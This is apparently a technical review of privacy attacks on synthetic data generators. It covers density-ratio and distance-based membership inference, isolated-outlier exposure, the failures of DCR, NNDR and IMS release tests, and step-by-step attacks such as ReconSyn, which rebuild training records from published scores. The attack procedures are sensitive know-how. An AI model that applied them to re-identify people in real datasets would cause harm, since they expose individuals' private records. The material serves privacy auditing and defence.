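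$$\frac{p_G(x)/|J(x)|}{p_R(x)/|J(x)|} = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

If the generator's density per dollar at \$20,000 is three times the population's, its density per log unit there is also three times the population's.

The proof applies to the true densities and only to changes that lose no information. Merging rare job titles into one category, as Sidorenko and Tiwald did with their lending data, can change the ratio because it discards the original titles. In practice, an attacker also has to estimate the densities, and the quality of the estimates depends on the encoding. Ward and colleagues found that their density estimation worked poorly with one-hot encoding, and that replacing each category with a number worked better than the alternatives they tried.

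### Calibrated distance as a simple version of the ratio

An attacker can make a similar correction with distances alone. For the calibrated version of their attack, Chen and colleagues trained a second generator on related data that did not overlap with the training set. The score subtracts one distance from the other:

$$d_{\text{cal}}(x) = d(x, S) - d(x, S_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $S$ is the output of the generator under attack and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the output of the second generator. A negative score means the target is closer to $S$ than one would expect.

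This is a special case of the density ratio, as van Breugel and colleagues explain. Chen and colleagues use $e^{-d(x,S)}$ as a stand-in for the generator's density. If $e^{-d(x,S_{\text{ref}})}$ stands in for the population's density, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{e^{-d(x,S)}}{e^{-d(x,S_{\text{ref}})}} = e^{-d_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

so ranking by the calibrated distance is the same as ranking by this rough estimate of the ratio. It is rough because each density depends on a single nearest record.

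The correction can reverse the result in the four-column example. The nearest synthetic records were 0.0375 from A and 0.345 from B. Suppose a second generator's nearest records are 0.035 from A and 0.50 from B. The calibrated distances are then 0.0025 for A and −0.155 for B, so any cut-off between these values correctly labels B a member and A a non-member.

Chen and colleagues found in their experiments on faces that the plain distance wrongly flagged simple images and missed complicated ones. Calibration corrected many of these mistakes and raised the AUC for every type of GAN they attacked. The largest gain was 0.2, for a hybrid of a GAN and a variational autoencoder.

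The same idea works for attacks on models that classify or predict. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and Cormode, 2021) adjusted each membership score for how hard the record is for any model to classify. This reduced false positives and raised the AUC by up to 0.10.

Calibration can introduce new errors. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that calibration works well for easy non-members but gives high scores to some difficult non-members that didn't have them before. These errors matter most to an attacker who wants almost no false positives.

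The blood test example shows how this could happen with synthetic data. An outlier who was not in the training set has a 1% chance that a synthetic record falls within 0.01 of their value. If the attacker estimates density by counting records in that interval, one record among 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.05, which is 100 times the population's density there. That non-member ranks above nearly everyone. Outliers who were members get such a score 18 times as often, but if non-members greatly outnumber members, many of the top scores will still belong to non-members.

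### Heart-failure patients on one kind of drug

Van Breugel and colleagues tested the attacks on a private dataset of 40,300 heart-failure patients and 35 columns, 25 of which hold yes-or-no values. A map of the data showed one small group clearly separate from the rest. These patients were taking angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood-pressure drug. The researchers generated synthetic data with the variational autoencoder TVAE and compared how accurately each attack identified members inside and outside this group.

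DOMIAS was considerably more accurate for the patients on the drug than for everyone else. Most of the older attacks made this group look safer than the majority. The exception was the calibrated distance, which also detected the extra risk. A hospital that relied on a plain distance attack could have wrongly concluded that the patients on the drug were the best protected.

The difference came mainly from the reference data. Van Breugel and colleagues also ran their density estimator without dividing by the population's density, and this version failed to show how exposed the group was. The experiment covers only one group and one generator, and its dataset is private, so other researchers can't check it. It shows that the plain attacks can get the order of risk wrong, but not how often this happens.

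The plain distance was not useless on these data. In another test, half of the patients were members and each attack named the 20% with the highest scores. The shares of correct answers were:

| Attack | Precision among the top 20% |
|---|---|
| DOMIAS | 86.2% |
| Plain distance to nearest record | 74.9% |
| Monte Carlo count | 74.2% |
| Calibrated distance | 57.0% |

The plain distance did far better than guessing and also beat its calibrated version. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that the plain attacks can find the most overfitted records but miss those in thinly populated regions. Having 35 columns may also help, because even a typical patient is then unlikely to have a near match by chance, so a very close synthetic record is more informative than in the blood test example. The weak result for the calibrated distance suggests that subtracting a noisy estimate can make the test worse.

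### How exposed isolated records are

Missing outliers matters because there is good reason to expect generators to leak them often. An isolated record may be the only training record from its part of the population. Attacks that don't use distance can test whether this leakage occurs.

Stadler and colleagues compared five outliers with five randomly chosen people in each of two datasets, Texas hospital stays and the Adult census data. They chose outliers with rare categories or extreme values, such as very high hospital charges. They trained each generator on 1,000 records. The shadow-model attack used summary statistics of the synthetic table.

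The randomly chosen people were almost perfectly protected. For four of the five Texas outliers, one version of the attack was right more than 60% of the time on average, whichever of three generators produced the data. Against the GAN, the attacker correctly identified one outlier's membership more than 99% of the time.

Some outliers were more exposed than others, and which one was most exposed depended on the generator and the attack. On the Adult data, one attack on the simplest generator was right at most 68% of the time for any outlier. Another attack on the same generator was right more than 84% of the time, and a different person was most exposed. A data holder therefore can't identify everyone at risk by running one attack on one generator.

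Running shadow-model attacks on everyone would take too long. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, needed between 1.5 and 6 hours per person, or up to 250 days for a dataset of 1,000. They propose choosing whom to test with the Achilles score, which is a record's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the real data:

$$V_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, x_{(j)})$$

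Here $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$th nearest other real record, and Meeus and colleagues set $k$ to 5. The calculation does not use the synthetic table, so a high score means that a person is isolated but does not show that the person was in the training set.

Meeus and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing ten people to attack: at random, by a rare value in any single column, and by how unlikely the whole record is if columns are assumed to be independent. They ran the same shadow-model attack on each group. The generators were Synthpop, which uses decision trees, and BayNet, a Bayesian network. The table gives the average AUC.

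| How the ten people were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely record | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Achilles score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The most isolated people were the most exposed in all four cases. On average, the attack's AUC was 7.2 percentage points higher for them than for the people picked by the best alternative method. The other methods can miss people whose individual characteristics are common but whose combination is rare, such as a widowed 19-year-old. The result held for a second type of attack and changed little when Meeus and colleagues used other distance measures or values of $k$ from 1 to 50.

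Distance is therefore useful for finding people at risk, even though a cut-off on distance to the synthetic data tends to miss them. Typical people aren't always safe, though. Stadler and colleagues found near-perfect protection for their random targets, but the attack on random people in the UK census had an AUC of 0.73 against Synthpop, which is well above guessing.

Removing the most isolated people might not solve the problem. Meeus and colleagues cite work on other machine learning models in which removing the most vulnerable records made the remaining ones more vulnerable. Removing these people would also make the synthetic data less useful for studying rare diseases or small minorities.

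Differential privacy limits the risk for everyone, but Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* that a typical person may lose much less privacy than $\varepsilon$ allows, while an outlier may lose nearly the full amount.

One proposed solution gives outliers less weight when training the generator. In a test on 6,000 simulated records, 120 were planted outliers with category values that no other record had. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the weighting lowered the AUC for the most isolated tenth of records from 0.88 to about 0.86. This improvement was small even though the planted outliers were unusually easy to recognise, and it was not consistent on the Adult data or German credit records.

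In synthetic text, the link between isolation and exposure can depend on whether the generator uses differential privacy. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, attacked three generators on four datasets. Without differential privacy, the attacker gained little or no advantage by targeting unusual texts instead of random ones. With differential privacy, unusual texts were more exposed than random ones at every value of $\varepsilon$ they tried, because the noise protected the random texts more.

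Sun and colleagues also found that no characteristic of a text predicted whether it would leak, and that the texts most exposed by one generator were not the most exposed by another. About 40% of the remaining leakage fell on a tenth of the records, but a different tenth each time. This agrees with the variation Stadler and colleagues saw among outliers but seems to conflict with the success of the Achilles score, although tables and text may behave differently. For tables, isolation is a good way to choose whom to test first, but a low Achilles score doesn't show that someone is safe.

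### When reference data are missing or different

The ratio requires some knowledge of the real population, which an attacker may not have, but van Breugel and colleagues report that even a little helps. Using data on Californian housing, they gave the attacker no reference records, only the average and standard deviation of one column, median income. The attacker treated that column as a bell curve and every value of the other columns as equally likely. This attack still worked better than one using the generator's density alone. Using density alone amounts to assuming that every possible record is equally common in the population, which is almost always wrong.

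An attacker's reference data may come from a somewhat different population. Van Breugel and colleagues tested this with a synthetic dataset based entirely on patients with diabetes, raising the share of people without diabetes in the reference data from 0 to 80%. DOMIAS became less accurate as the two populations diverged, but for small and moderate differences it still did better than the same density estimator without reference data.

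Large differences between the training and reference data can produce misleading scores. If every training patient has diabetes but only 20% of reference patients do, records typical of diabetes are up to five times as common in the synthetic data as in the reference data. Patients with such records then get a ratio of up to 5, even if the generator has memorised nobody. The attacker has learned that the training set consisted of people with diabetes, but could mistake this for evidence that a particular patient was in it.

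The correction can work even when the match is imperfect. Chen and colleagues calibrated their attack on celebrity photographs with a generator trained on a different collection of faces, and the calibration still improved the results. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend that data holders testing their own release use a holdout set as reference data, since an attacker with perfectly matched reference data is the worst case.

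Even well-matched reference data contain few outliers. With 10,000 reference records, the attacker in the blood test example would expect to find an average of only 0.1 records within 0.01 of the outlier. Counting would usually give a population density of zero, and the ratio would be undefined. The attacker therefore has to smooth the density estimate by using records further away, and the result depends on the amount of smoothing. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that small errors in estimating the population's density can cause large errors in the score.

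### Tables with many columns

Density gets much harder to estimate as the number of columns grows. In the blood test example, about 8% of people are within 0.1 of the average. With five independent columns of this kind, only about three people in a million are that close to the average on all five. With 35 columns, the share is below one in $10^{38}$, so a dataset of 40,000 patients would almost certainly contain nobody that close. Real columns are related, so the problem is less extreme, but most regions are still nearly empty.

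Researchers have tried to solve this problem in several ways. Van Breugel and colleagues used a neural network to learn the density, which worked better than simple smoothing when there was enough data and worse when there was little. For photographs, they first compressed each image into 128 numbers. DOMIAS then outperformed the older attacks, but its precision among the top 2% of scores was only 66%, compared with 55% for the next best attack. Ward and colleagues found that simple smoothing worked better than a neural network for their own attack, perhaps because it gives direct control over how local the estimate is. In their simulation with 40 columns, the plain distance test identified about twice as many members as DOMIAS before wrongly flagging a non-member.

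Pathak and colleagues avoid the problem because their two curves describe only the distance, a single number whose density is easy to estimate. But they use the same curves for everyone, so they don't correct for how common a person's record is. A typical non-member at a distance of 0.04 gets the same probability of membership as an outlier at 0.04, although the close match is much stronger evidence of membership for the outlier.

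An attacker who knows how the generator works can simplify the estimate without losing that correction. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes*, attacked two generators that satisfy differential privacy and learn relationships between small groups of columns. The attack on MST, which uses pairs of columns, works as follows:

1. Run the generator several times on samples of the reference data and record which pairs of columns it chooses to measure.
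2. For each pair, find how common the target's two values are in the synthetic table, and divide this by how common they are in the reference data.
3. Add up the ratios, giving more weight to pairs that the generator chose more often.

A pair such as age and income has far fewer possible combinations than a full record, so the attacker can estimate each ratio from many people. According to Cormode and colleagues, a later attack by the same group is DOMIAS with a density estimate designed for this type of generator.

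The approach won a 2023 competition on attacking synthetic data. Entrants had 201,279 reference records with 15 columns and had to identify the households in the training set. Golob and colleagues report that the approach was very successful at high values of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the added noise makes the synthetic data reveal little about the training set, and a better density estimate can't recover the lost information.

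## Datasets that pass the distance tests and still expose people

Release tests can miss leaks that are obvious to anyone who sees the real data. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed this by constructing synthetic data that pass the company version of the DCR test, as well as the IMS and NNDR tests, but still reveal real records. For the real data, they used 2,000 invented people with two numerical columns, each following a bell curve around zero. Half were the training set and half the holdout set. They treated the 108 training records more than 2.15 from the centre as outliers.

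### A copy of the holdout set

One of the tables is an exact copy of the holdout set. The company test compares synthetic records with holdout records, which are identical here, so the 5th percentiles are equal, and a tie counts as a pass. IMS and NNDR also tie. The data holder could therefore publish the exact records of 1,000 people, half of the confidential data, and pass every test.

Some of the other tests called DCR also fail here. Every synthetic record is at distance zero from the holdout set, so the share of records closer to the training set is 0%, which looks ideal. The ratio that Wang and colleagues use has a denominator of zero, so it can't fall below 1, which would be the warning sign. All these tests use the holdout set as a baseline, and none checks whether the holdout records themselves have leaked.

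A generator that never sees the holdout set could produce this table only by an extraordinary coincidence. Human error could also produce it, for example if someone uploads the wrong file.

### Outliers hidden by padding

Another table contains all 108 training outliers, each moved by a tiny amount, plus 5,000 copies of the point (0, 0). There are no exact matches, so the table passes IMS. The moved outliers make up only 2.1% of the rows, so the 5th percentile of the distances falls among the copies of (0, 0), and the moved outliers have no effect on it.

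The padding also has to be far enough from the training data, and a calculation shows that it usually is. With 1,000 training records spread in this way, the closest 5% of holdout records lie within about 0.014 of a training record. The training record nearest to (0, 0) is typically about 0.04 away, and more than 0.014 away in about 90% of random training sets. Similarly, the 5th percentile of NNDR for holdout records is about 0.22, and the ratio at (0, 0) exceeds that about 95% of the time.

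Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) give a version small enough to check by eye. It has ten training records, ten holdout records, and a synthetic table with three slightly altered outliers and 70 copies of (0, 0). The outliers make up 4.1% of the synthetic table, again just under 5%.

Measuring from training records to synthetic ones instead would catch the larger table. Almost 11% of the training records have a near copy in it, so the 5th percentile of those distances is close to zero. But this test would also miss the problem if the table contained only five of the outliers. The ratio that Wang and colleagues use would then be about 0.95, which is within ordinary sampling error of 1.

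The result of the share test is almost arbitrary, because all 5,000 copies of (0, 0) have the same nearest real record. The share is 100% if that record is in the training set and 2% if it is in the holdout set, but the outliers are equally exposed in both cases.

### Holes left by a filter

*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes similarity filtering as widely used. Deleting the synthetic records closest to real ones should make a table more likely to pass the distance tests, but it also leaves an empty space around each real person's record.

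Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 synthetic tables directly from the bell curves, without training a generator on anybody's record. They used a similarity filter to keep only the tables that passed all the tests, then plotted the results. The plot had a hole around every training outlier, and an attacker can find the outlier's record at the centre of the hole. Outliers are the easiest records to find because their holes are separate from one another. The unfiltered tables contained no information about the training set, so the whole leak came from the filter.

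*Empirical privacy metrics*, a 2024 talk by Desfontaines, gives a real example from a COVID-19 tracking app. A map shows one true location and 400 "anonymized" points scattered around it. None of the points falls within a wide circle around the true location, so anyone can find that location by looking at the center of the empty circle.

A single table of 1,000 records would not show the holes clearly, because the edges of the data are mostly empty anyway. The number of tables needed also grows quickly with the number of columns. Ganev and De Cristofaro divided the space into small cells and looked for cells that stayed empty, with a limit of 12 hours:

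| Columns | Synthetic tables drawn | Outliers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 100% |
| 3 | about 4.1 million | 84% |
| 4 | about 3.5 million | 1% |
| 5 | 757,000 | almost none |

Searching for everyone at once is therefore infeasible in a table with 20 columns, but checking one known person is much easier. If the attacker can ask the generator for records with chosen values, they can set every column but one to the target's values, see which values of the remaining column never appear, and repeat for each column. This takes seconds even with more than 100 columns.

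Filters on language models leak in the same way. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter that blocks output resembling its training data. If Copilot produces a passage with the filter on, the passage was probably not in the training data. They tested code added to a popular project on different dates and inferred that GitHub had probably last collected training data in October 2021.

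### What the tests leave out

The padded table passes because the test uses a percentile. Du and Li (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, object that good protection on average doesn't justify sacrificing a few people, and that re-identifying even one person is commonly regarded as a breach. Padding could still hide the 108 outliers at a lower percentile, but at the 1st percentile it would take about 10,700 rows instead of about 2,050. Comparing the single closest records would flag this table, but it would also reject many harmless ones, since one coincidence could decide the result.

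Averages can also mislead when the test compares synthetic records with a holdout set. This comparison shows whether the generator has learned the general pattern, but a generator can do that and still memorise a few unusual records. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that generalising well for the average record doesn't establish privacy, which depends on the worst case.

The tests also never compare the output with and without a particular person in the training set. Du and Li give the example of a population that forms two tight clusters, where an accurate synthetic table will have many records very close to real ones even if any one person is left out of the training set. A holdout set corrects for this general closeness, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a given person. The filter produces the opposite case, where the output looks safely distant but contains a hole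 that appears only because the person's record was in the training set.

Du and Li propose a score that makes the missing comparison. They train 80 generators on random subsets of the data, with each person in about half of the subsets. They measure how much including each person changes that person's nearest synthetic record, and report the largest change. This fixes both faults but requires training many generators. Du and Li acknowledge that the score can still fail. A "generator" that adds the same large constant to every real record can appear low-risk, although anyone who knows how it works can subtract the constant and recover the entire dataset.

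Each test also evaluates one table at a time, and chance strongly affects the result. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 tables from the bell curves without using the training data. All were safe, but only 274 passed all three tests. The DCR test alone passed 48%, roughly as expected, because the synthetic and holdout records are both random samples from the same population, and either may happen to lie closer to the training set. When they instead kept one synthetic table and split the real data at random 1,000 times, the table passed all three tests in 380 splits.

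A data holder who keeps generating tables until one passes will usually get a pass. If each attempt has a 27.4% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 96% of the time. The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues recommends that evaluations of a generator report results both for individual tables and for several tables together. They add that the result for the specific table may matter most when deciding whether to release it.

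### How published scores leak membership

Companies compute the scores they show to customers from the private data, so the scores can reveal information that the synthetic table does not.

The attack that Ganev and De Cristofaro call DifferenceAttack needs only two scores. The attacker generates a synthetic table and requests its identical match share, then adds the target's record to the table and requests the share again. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 rows match a training record, so the first score is 0.300%. The second score is 4/1,001, or 0.3996%, if the target is a member, and 3/1,001, or 0.2997%, if not. The attacker multiplies each score by the number of rows to see whether the number of matches has gone up.

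Publishing only the pass or fail result, without the score, may not help. If a single match is enough to fail the IMS test, an attacker can add the target's record to a table that passes. The result changes to a fail only if the target is a member.

The same method can reveal an unknown detail about a member. If the attacker knows everything except a diagnosis with ten possible values, they submit ten versions of the record. The version that raises the match count has the right diagnosis.

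Ganev and De Cristofaro tried DifferenceAttack on an outlier from a six-column version of the Adult data, the same record they used to time three published attacks. It had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators, while the published attacks had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95. DifferenceAttack gets its answer from a calculation on the training set and would work equally well if the generator produced random noise, so its higher AUC does not mean that the generators leaked more than the published attacks suggested. The attack is also easiest to interpret for outliers, because a typical person's record may match someone else's.

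### Reconstructing the outliers

DifferenceAttack requires a target's record, but the other attack, ReconSyn, starts without any real records. It works in four steps:

1. Generate a large synthetic sample, group similar records together, and pick the smallest groups. These show roughly where the outliers are.
2. Generate many more tables and ask for the distances of the records in those groups. A distance of zero means that the record is an exact copy of a training record.
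3. For records that are close but not exact, change one column at a time to find out which columns are wrong.
4. Try the possible values for each wrong column until the distance reaches zero.

The scores summarise a whole table, so the attacker has to work out the distance for a single record. They can do this by submitting the record with 100 copies of a common record whose distance they already know. Suppose the score is the average distance, where distance is the number of columns in which a row differs from its nearest training record, and the common record's distance is two. If the average over all 101 rows is 203/101, the distances add up to 203. The copies account for 200, so the record of interest differs in three columns. The copies also help the table pass, which matters because the attacker is assumed to see scores only for tables that pass.

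The third step works because Hamming distance counts the columns that differ. Suppose a four-column record has a distance of 1. If changing the age raises the distance to 2, the age was probably right. If changing the region leaves the distance at 1, the region was probably wrong, and the attacker tries other regions. Checking one column at a time takes far fewer attempts than trying every possible record.

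The results below are ranges across five generators, all trained without differential privacy. "Sampling" means the first two steps, and "searching" means all four.

| Data | Columns | Training outliers | Found by sampling | Found after searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, reduced version | 6 | 192 | 96–100% | not needed |
| Adult | 14 | 116 | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| US census | 41 | 193 | 15–84% | 82–99% |
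| Handwritten digits | 65 | 488 | 0% | 80–99% |

The figures for handwritten digits include images with one wrong pixel. For the other datasets, a distance of zero confirms each match, so the attacker knows which records are real.

The digit images give the clearest evidence that the leak comes from the scores. The generators' closest images still differed from the real outliers in at least six pixels, but the attacker recovered the outliers by using the scores to correct those images. Ganev and De Cristofaro also tried a generator that picked values at random from each column, and another that reproduced each column separately but ignored the relationships between columns. With either generator, the attacker recovered about 79% of all training records in the reduced Adult data, including all 192 outliers.

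### Why differential privacy does not cover the scores

If the generator is differentially private, the guarantee covers the synthetic records and anything calculated from them without using the real data again. Calculating a distance to the training set uses the real data, so the guarantee doesn't cover the result.

The definition of differential privacy shows how badly the guarantee fails. Suppose the attacker submits a table in which the target's record is the only possible match. The match count is certain to be 1 if the target is in the training set and certain to be 0 if not. Applying the definition to the outcome "one match" gives

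$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta$$

This holds only if $\delta$ is at least 1, which guarantees nothing. Adding more noise when training the generator makes no difference, because the score is exact.

Ganev and De Cristofaro confirmed this on the reduced Adult data, using four generators with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, at 1, and with no limit. ReconSyn recovered more than 95% of the outliers in every case, even at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, where differential privacy on its own would give strong protection.

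Other steps that use the private data can break the guarantee too. Debenedetti and colleagues removed near-duplicate photographs from a training set before training an image classifier with differential privacy. One person's photograph could then determine whether 256 similar ones stayed in the data. The training software reported an $\varepsilon$ of 1, but an attack showed that the true value for the whole process was at least 7.5.

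A data holder could also add noise to the distance scores, but each noisy score uses some of the total privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 1,000 scores at $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 use a total of $\varepsilon$ = 10. Limiting the number of scores would help, but Ganev and De Cristofaro note that customers often run the software on their own computers, where the vendor can't monitor it. Both measures also conflict with the promise of unlimited synthetic data.

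The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues still recommends testing generators that satisfy differential privacy, unless $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. The data holder can run the tests internally and keep the exact scores private, or count any published score toward the total privacy loss.

### Are the examples too contrived?

If a company claims that any table that passes is anonymous, one table that passes and exposes people refutes the claim, however unlikely that table is. A vendor could reply that no real generator copies the holdout set or buries outliers under 5,000 identical rows. Ganev and De Cristofaro concede in their 2026 paper that such examples are "intentionally extreme" and fairly compare them to unit tests, the small checks that programmers use to see whether software handles simple cases correctly.

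Desfontaines goes further and argues that neural networks trained to score well on a privacy measure will learn less obvious ways to do so without protecting privacy. That is plausible when the measure is part of the training objective or developers use it to choose between versions of a generator. But the talk gives no example of a generator that did this, and the argument is weaker when developers only compute the score after training. Filters are a more practical concern because data holders already use them, and they leave holes even when nobody is trying to game the measure.

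The attacks on the scores also assume generous access. The attacker can generate as many tables as they like, add or remove rows, and get an exact score for every table that passes. ReconSyn used 1,000 rounds of sampling on most datasets and 5,000 on the digits. Ganev and De Cristofaro defend these assumptions by noting that companies advertise all three features. An employee who is allowed to use a synthetic data platform but not to see the customer records behind it could have this access. ReconSyn requires no real records and no knowledge of how the generator works, so its assumptions are less generous than those of many shadow-model attacks.

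Someone who downloads a single table from a hospital's website is in a much weaker position. Ganev and De Cristofaro tried a version of ReconSyn with one table and one set of scores. On the reduced Adult data, it found 8% to 17% of the outliers, but only 13% to 32% of its guesses were right. It found none in the other datasets. The near-complete reconstructions are therefore evidence against giving users repeated access to exact scores, but weak evidence about the risk of publishing one table without scores.

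Ganev and De Cristofaro sent their findings to the two main companies that used these measures and gave them 90 days to respond. One company stopped offering its privacy filters alongside differentially private training. The other added support for differential privacy but kept the similarity measures.

The constructed tables prove that passing a distance test doesn't guarantee privacy. We can't use them to estimate how often ordinary generators pass while leaking, because they weren't sampled from such generators. That requires attacks on real generators. For example, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines successfully attacked every combination of generator and dataset they tried, often where standard software had rated the generator "safe".

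## Experiments that set distance tests against trained attacks

Yao and colleagues made more than 10,000 synthetic tables with ordinary generators and ran companies' release tests on them. They then ran the same tables through trained attacks, which learn from examples to recognize leaks. Nearly all the tables passed the release tests, but in most setups the attacks could detect whether certain people had been in the training set.

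### Tables that passed and records that leaked

The main experiment used three older generators on three datasets, nine setups in all. The simplest generator, IndHist, draws each column separately from the values in the training set, so it ignores any relationship between columns. The others were CTGAN and BayNet, which is a Bayesian network. The data came from the Adult census sample, the 2011 UK census, and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign.

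In each setup, Yao and colleagues used the Achilles score to pick the 100 most isolated records and ran a shadow-model attack on each. The attack is based on matches between the synthetic records and the target on random subsets of columns. They tested each attack on tables from 1,000 generators trained on the real training set, replacing the target with a random holdout record for half of the generators. The other records stayed the same, so the AUC measures how exposed the target is in that particular dataset.

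For the release test, they used the company version of DCR, which compares the 5th percentiles of distances to the training set. They also ran a stricter test that requires a pass on DCR, NNDR and IMS together. In seven of the nine setups, every table passed both tests. The other two used BayNet. On the UK census, 1.1% of its tables failed DCR and 12% failed the stricter test. On the bank data, none failed DCR and 0.4% failed the stricter test.

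The attacks still worked. In most setups, their AUC was at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the targets and above 0.8 for some.

These targets were outliers, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one setup, BayNet on the Adult data. Every table again passed the distance tests, but the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. With 1,000 tables per person, guessing would rarely give an AUC outside 0.46 to 0.54, so luck doesn't explain these results. The 54 people are the stronger evidence, because an AUC of 0.6 is a modest leak.

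In the same setup, Yao and colleagues tried every percentile from 0 to 10, and every table passed at all of them. This includes percentile 0, where the test compares only the worst cases, the single closest synthetic record and the single closest holdout record.

Only 48% of the tables that Ganev and De Cristofaro drew directly from the true population passed the DCR test, so a generator whose tables always pass is probably producing records that lie further from real people than other real people do. IndHist is the clearest example. It draws age, education and job separately, so it can produce retired 20-year-olds with doctorates. Such records resemble no real person, and this inaccuracy counts as privacy under the test.

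### The only person from "Holland-Netherlands"

The most exposed record in the nine setups had an AUC of 0.94, in tables that CTGAN made from the Adult data. Yao and colleagues traced this to the person's native country, "Holland-Netherlands", a value that no one else among the 48,842 people in the data has. Of the CTGAN models trained with this record, 92% produced at least one synthetic person from "Holland-Netherlands", while none of the models trained without it did.

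An attacker could therefore ignore the other columns and just look for that value. Take one table made with the target and one made without. In 92% of such pairs, only the first contains the value, and the attacker ranks them correctly. In the other 8%, neither does, and the attacker has to toss a coin:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.92 \times 1 + 0.08 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.96$$

This is slightly better than the trained attack. It also finds the target 92% of the time without a single false accusation.

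A generator doesn't have to memorise anybody to leak in this way. Suppose the training set and the synthetic table each have 1,000 records, and the generator reproduces every value exactly as often as it occurs. Each synthetic record then has a one in 1,000 chance of coming from "Holland-Netherlands", and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

That alone gives an AUC of 0.82. Even IndHist, which draws each column independently, would leak this person's membership. CTGAN's 92% corresponds to an average of at least 2.5 such records per table, more than an accurate generator would produce. The excess probably arises because CTGAN's design steers the model towards learning rare categories, as Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*.

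The distance test misses all this because the synthetic records from "Holland-Netherlands" were not the closest to the target. An invented case with 15 columns, where distance is the number of columns that differ, shows how that happens.

| Synthetic record | Native country | Other 14 columns | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Same rare value | 7 differ | 7 |
| Q | Different | 2 differ | 3 |

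The target's distance to closest record is 3, measured to Q, an ordinary near match that could have appeared without the target. P proves that the target was in the training set, but the calculation leaves it out because it is further away than Q.

Giving the country column more weight would make P the nearest record once a mismatch in country counted for more than five mismatches elsewhere, but that weighting would be wrong for someone identifiable by an unusual job, or by a combination of age and marital status. A trained attack can find the right weights for each person because some of its random subsets contain the country column and little else. For those subsets, the count of matches is often above zero when the target is in the training set and always zero when the target is not.

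A data holder could stop this leak by merging rare values into one category before training, as Sidorenko and Tiwald did with their lending data. Yao and colleagues accept that a separate check for unique values would also have caught it, but they argue that each such check covers only one kind of leak, and that others come from combinations of columns. They examined only this record in detail, so it is unclear how many of the other exposed people had a single revealing value.

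### Attacks on diffusion models

Diffusion models take longer to train, so Yao and colleagues used a different attack on them, from *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025). After one round of training, this attack can score any number of people.

The attack relies on how a diffusion model learns. During training, the software mixes random noise into a real record and the model has to predict what the noise was. An attacker who has the model can repeat this exercise with the target. If $x_0$ is the target's record and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the noisy record at step $t$ is

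$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that later steps contain more noise. The model's error is

$$\ell = \lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is its prediction. The error tends to be lower for members, because the model has practised on their records.

A single error is an unreliable sign of membership because it depends heavily on the noise the attacker draws. Against TabDDPM, a diffusion model for single tables, Wu and colleagues got an AUC of at most 0.67 with one fixed draw. The best of 1,000 draws gave 0.73, but a real attacker wouldn't know which draw that was. They therefore computed the error for 300 draws at each of seven noise levels, giving 2,100 numbers per record. They then trained a small neural network to recognise members from these numbers, using models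 whose training sets were known. The AUC rose to 0.79. Against ClavaDDPM, which generates several linked tables, it was 0.72.

An attacker who has only the synthetic table can't compute these errors directly. Wu and colleagues instead train their own diffusion model on the synthetic table and measure that model's errors. Its training data includes no real records, but the model still contains traces of the original training set.

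The attack won all four tracks of a 2025 contest that researchers at Canada's Vector Institute organised. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Entrants received the training sets for 30 practice models, along with either the models themselves or only their synthetic data. They then had to pick out the members of the training sets for 20 new models. The contest drew over 700 submissions from 71 participants. The score was the share of members found at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%.

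| What the winning attacker had | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 46% | 35% |
| Only the synthetic data | 25% | 23% |

These are clear leaks, but few individual claims of membership would be reliable on their own. If a tenth of the people tested were members, an attacker with a true positive rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 10% would be right about 22% of the time when labeling someone a member.

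The runner-up among attackers with only single-table synthetic data scored 22% and did use distance. The team trained a classifier on several inputs, including other attacks' scores and Gower distances from the target to the synthetic records. Shafieinejad and colleagues don't report how much the distances contributed.

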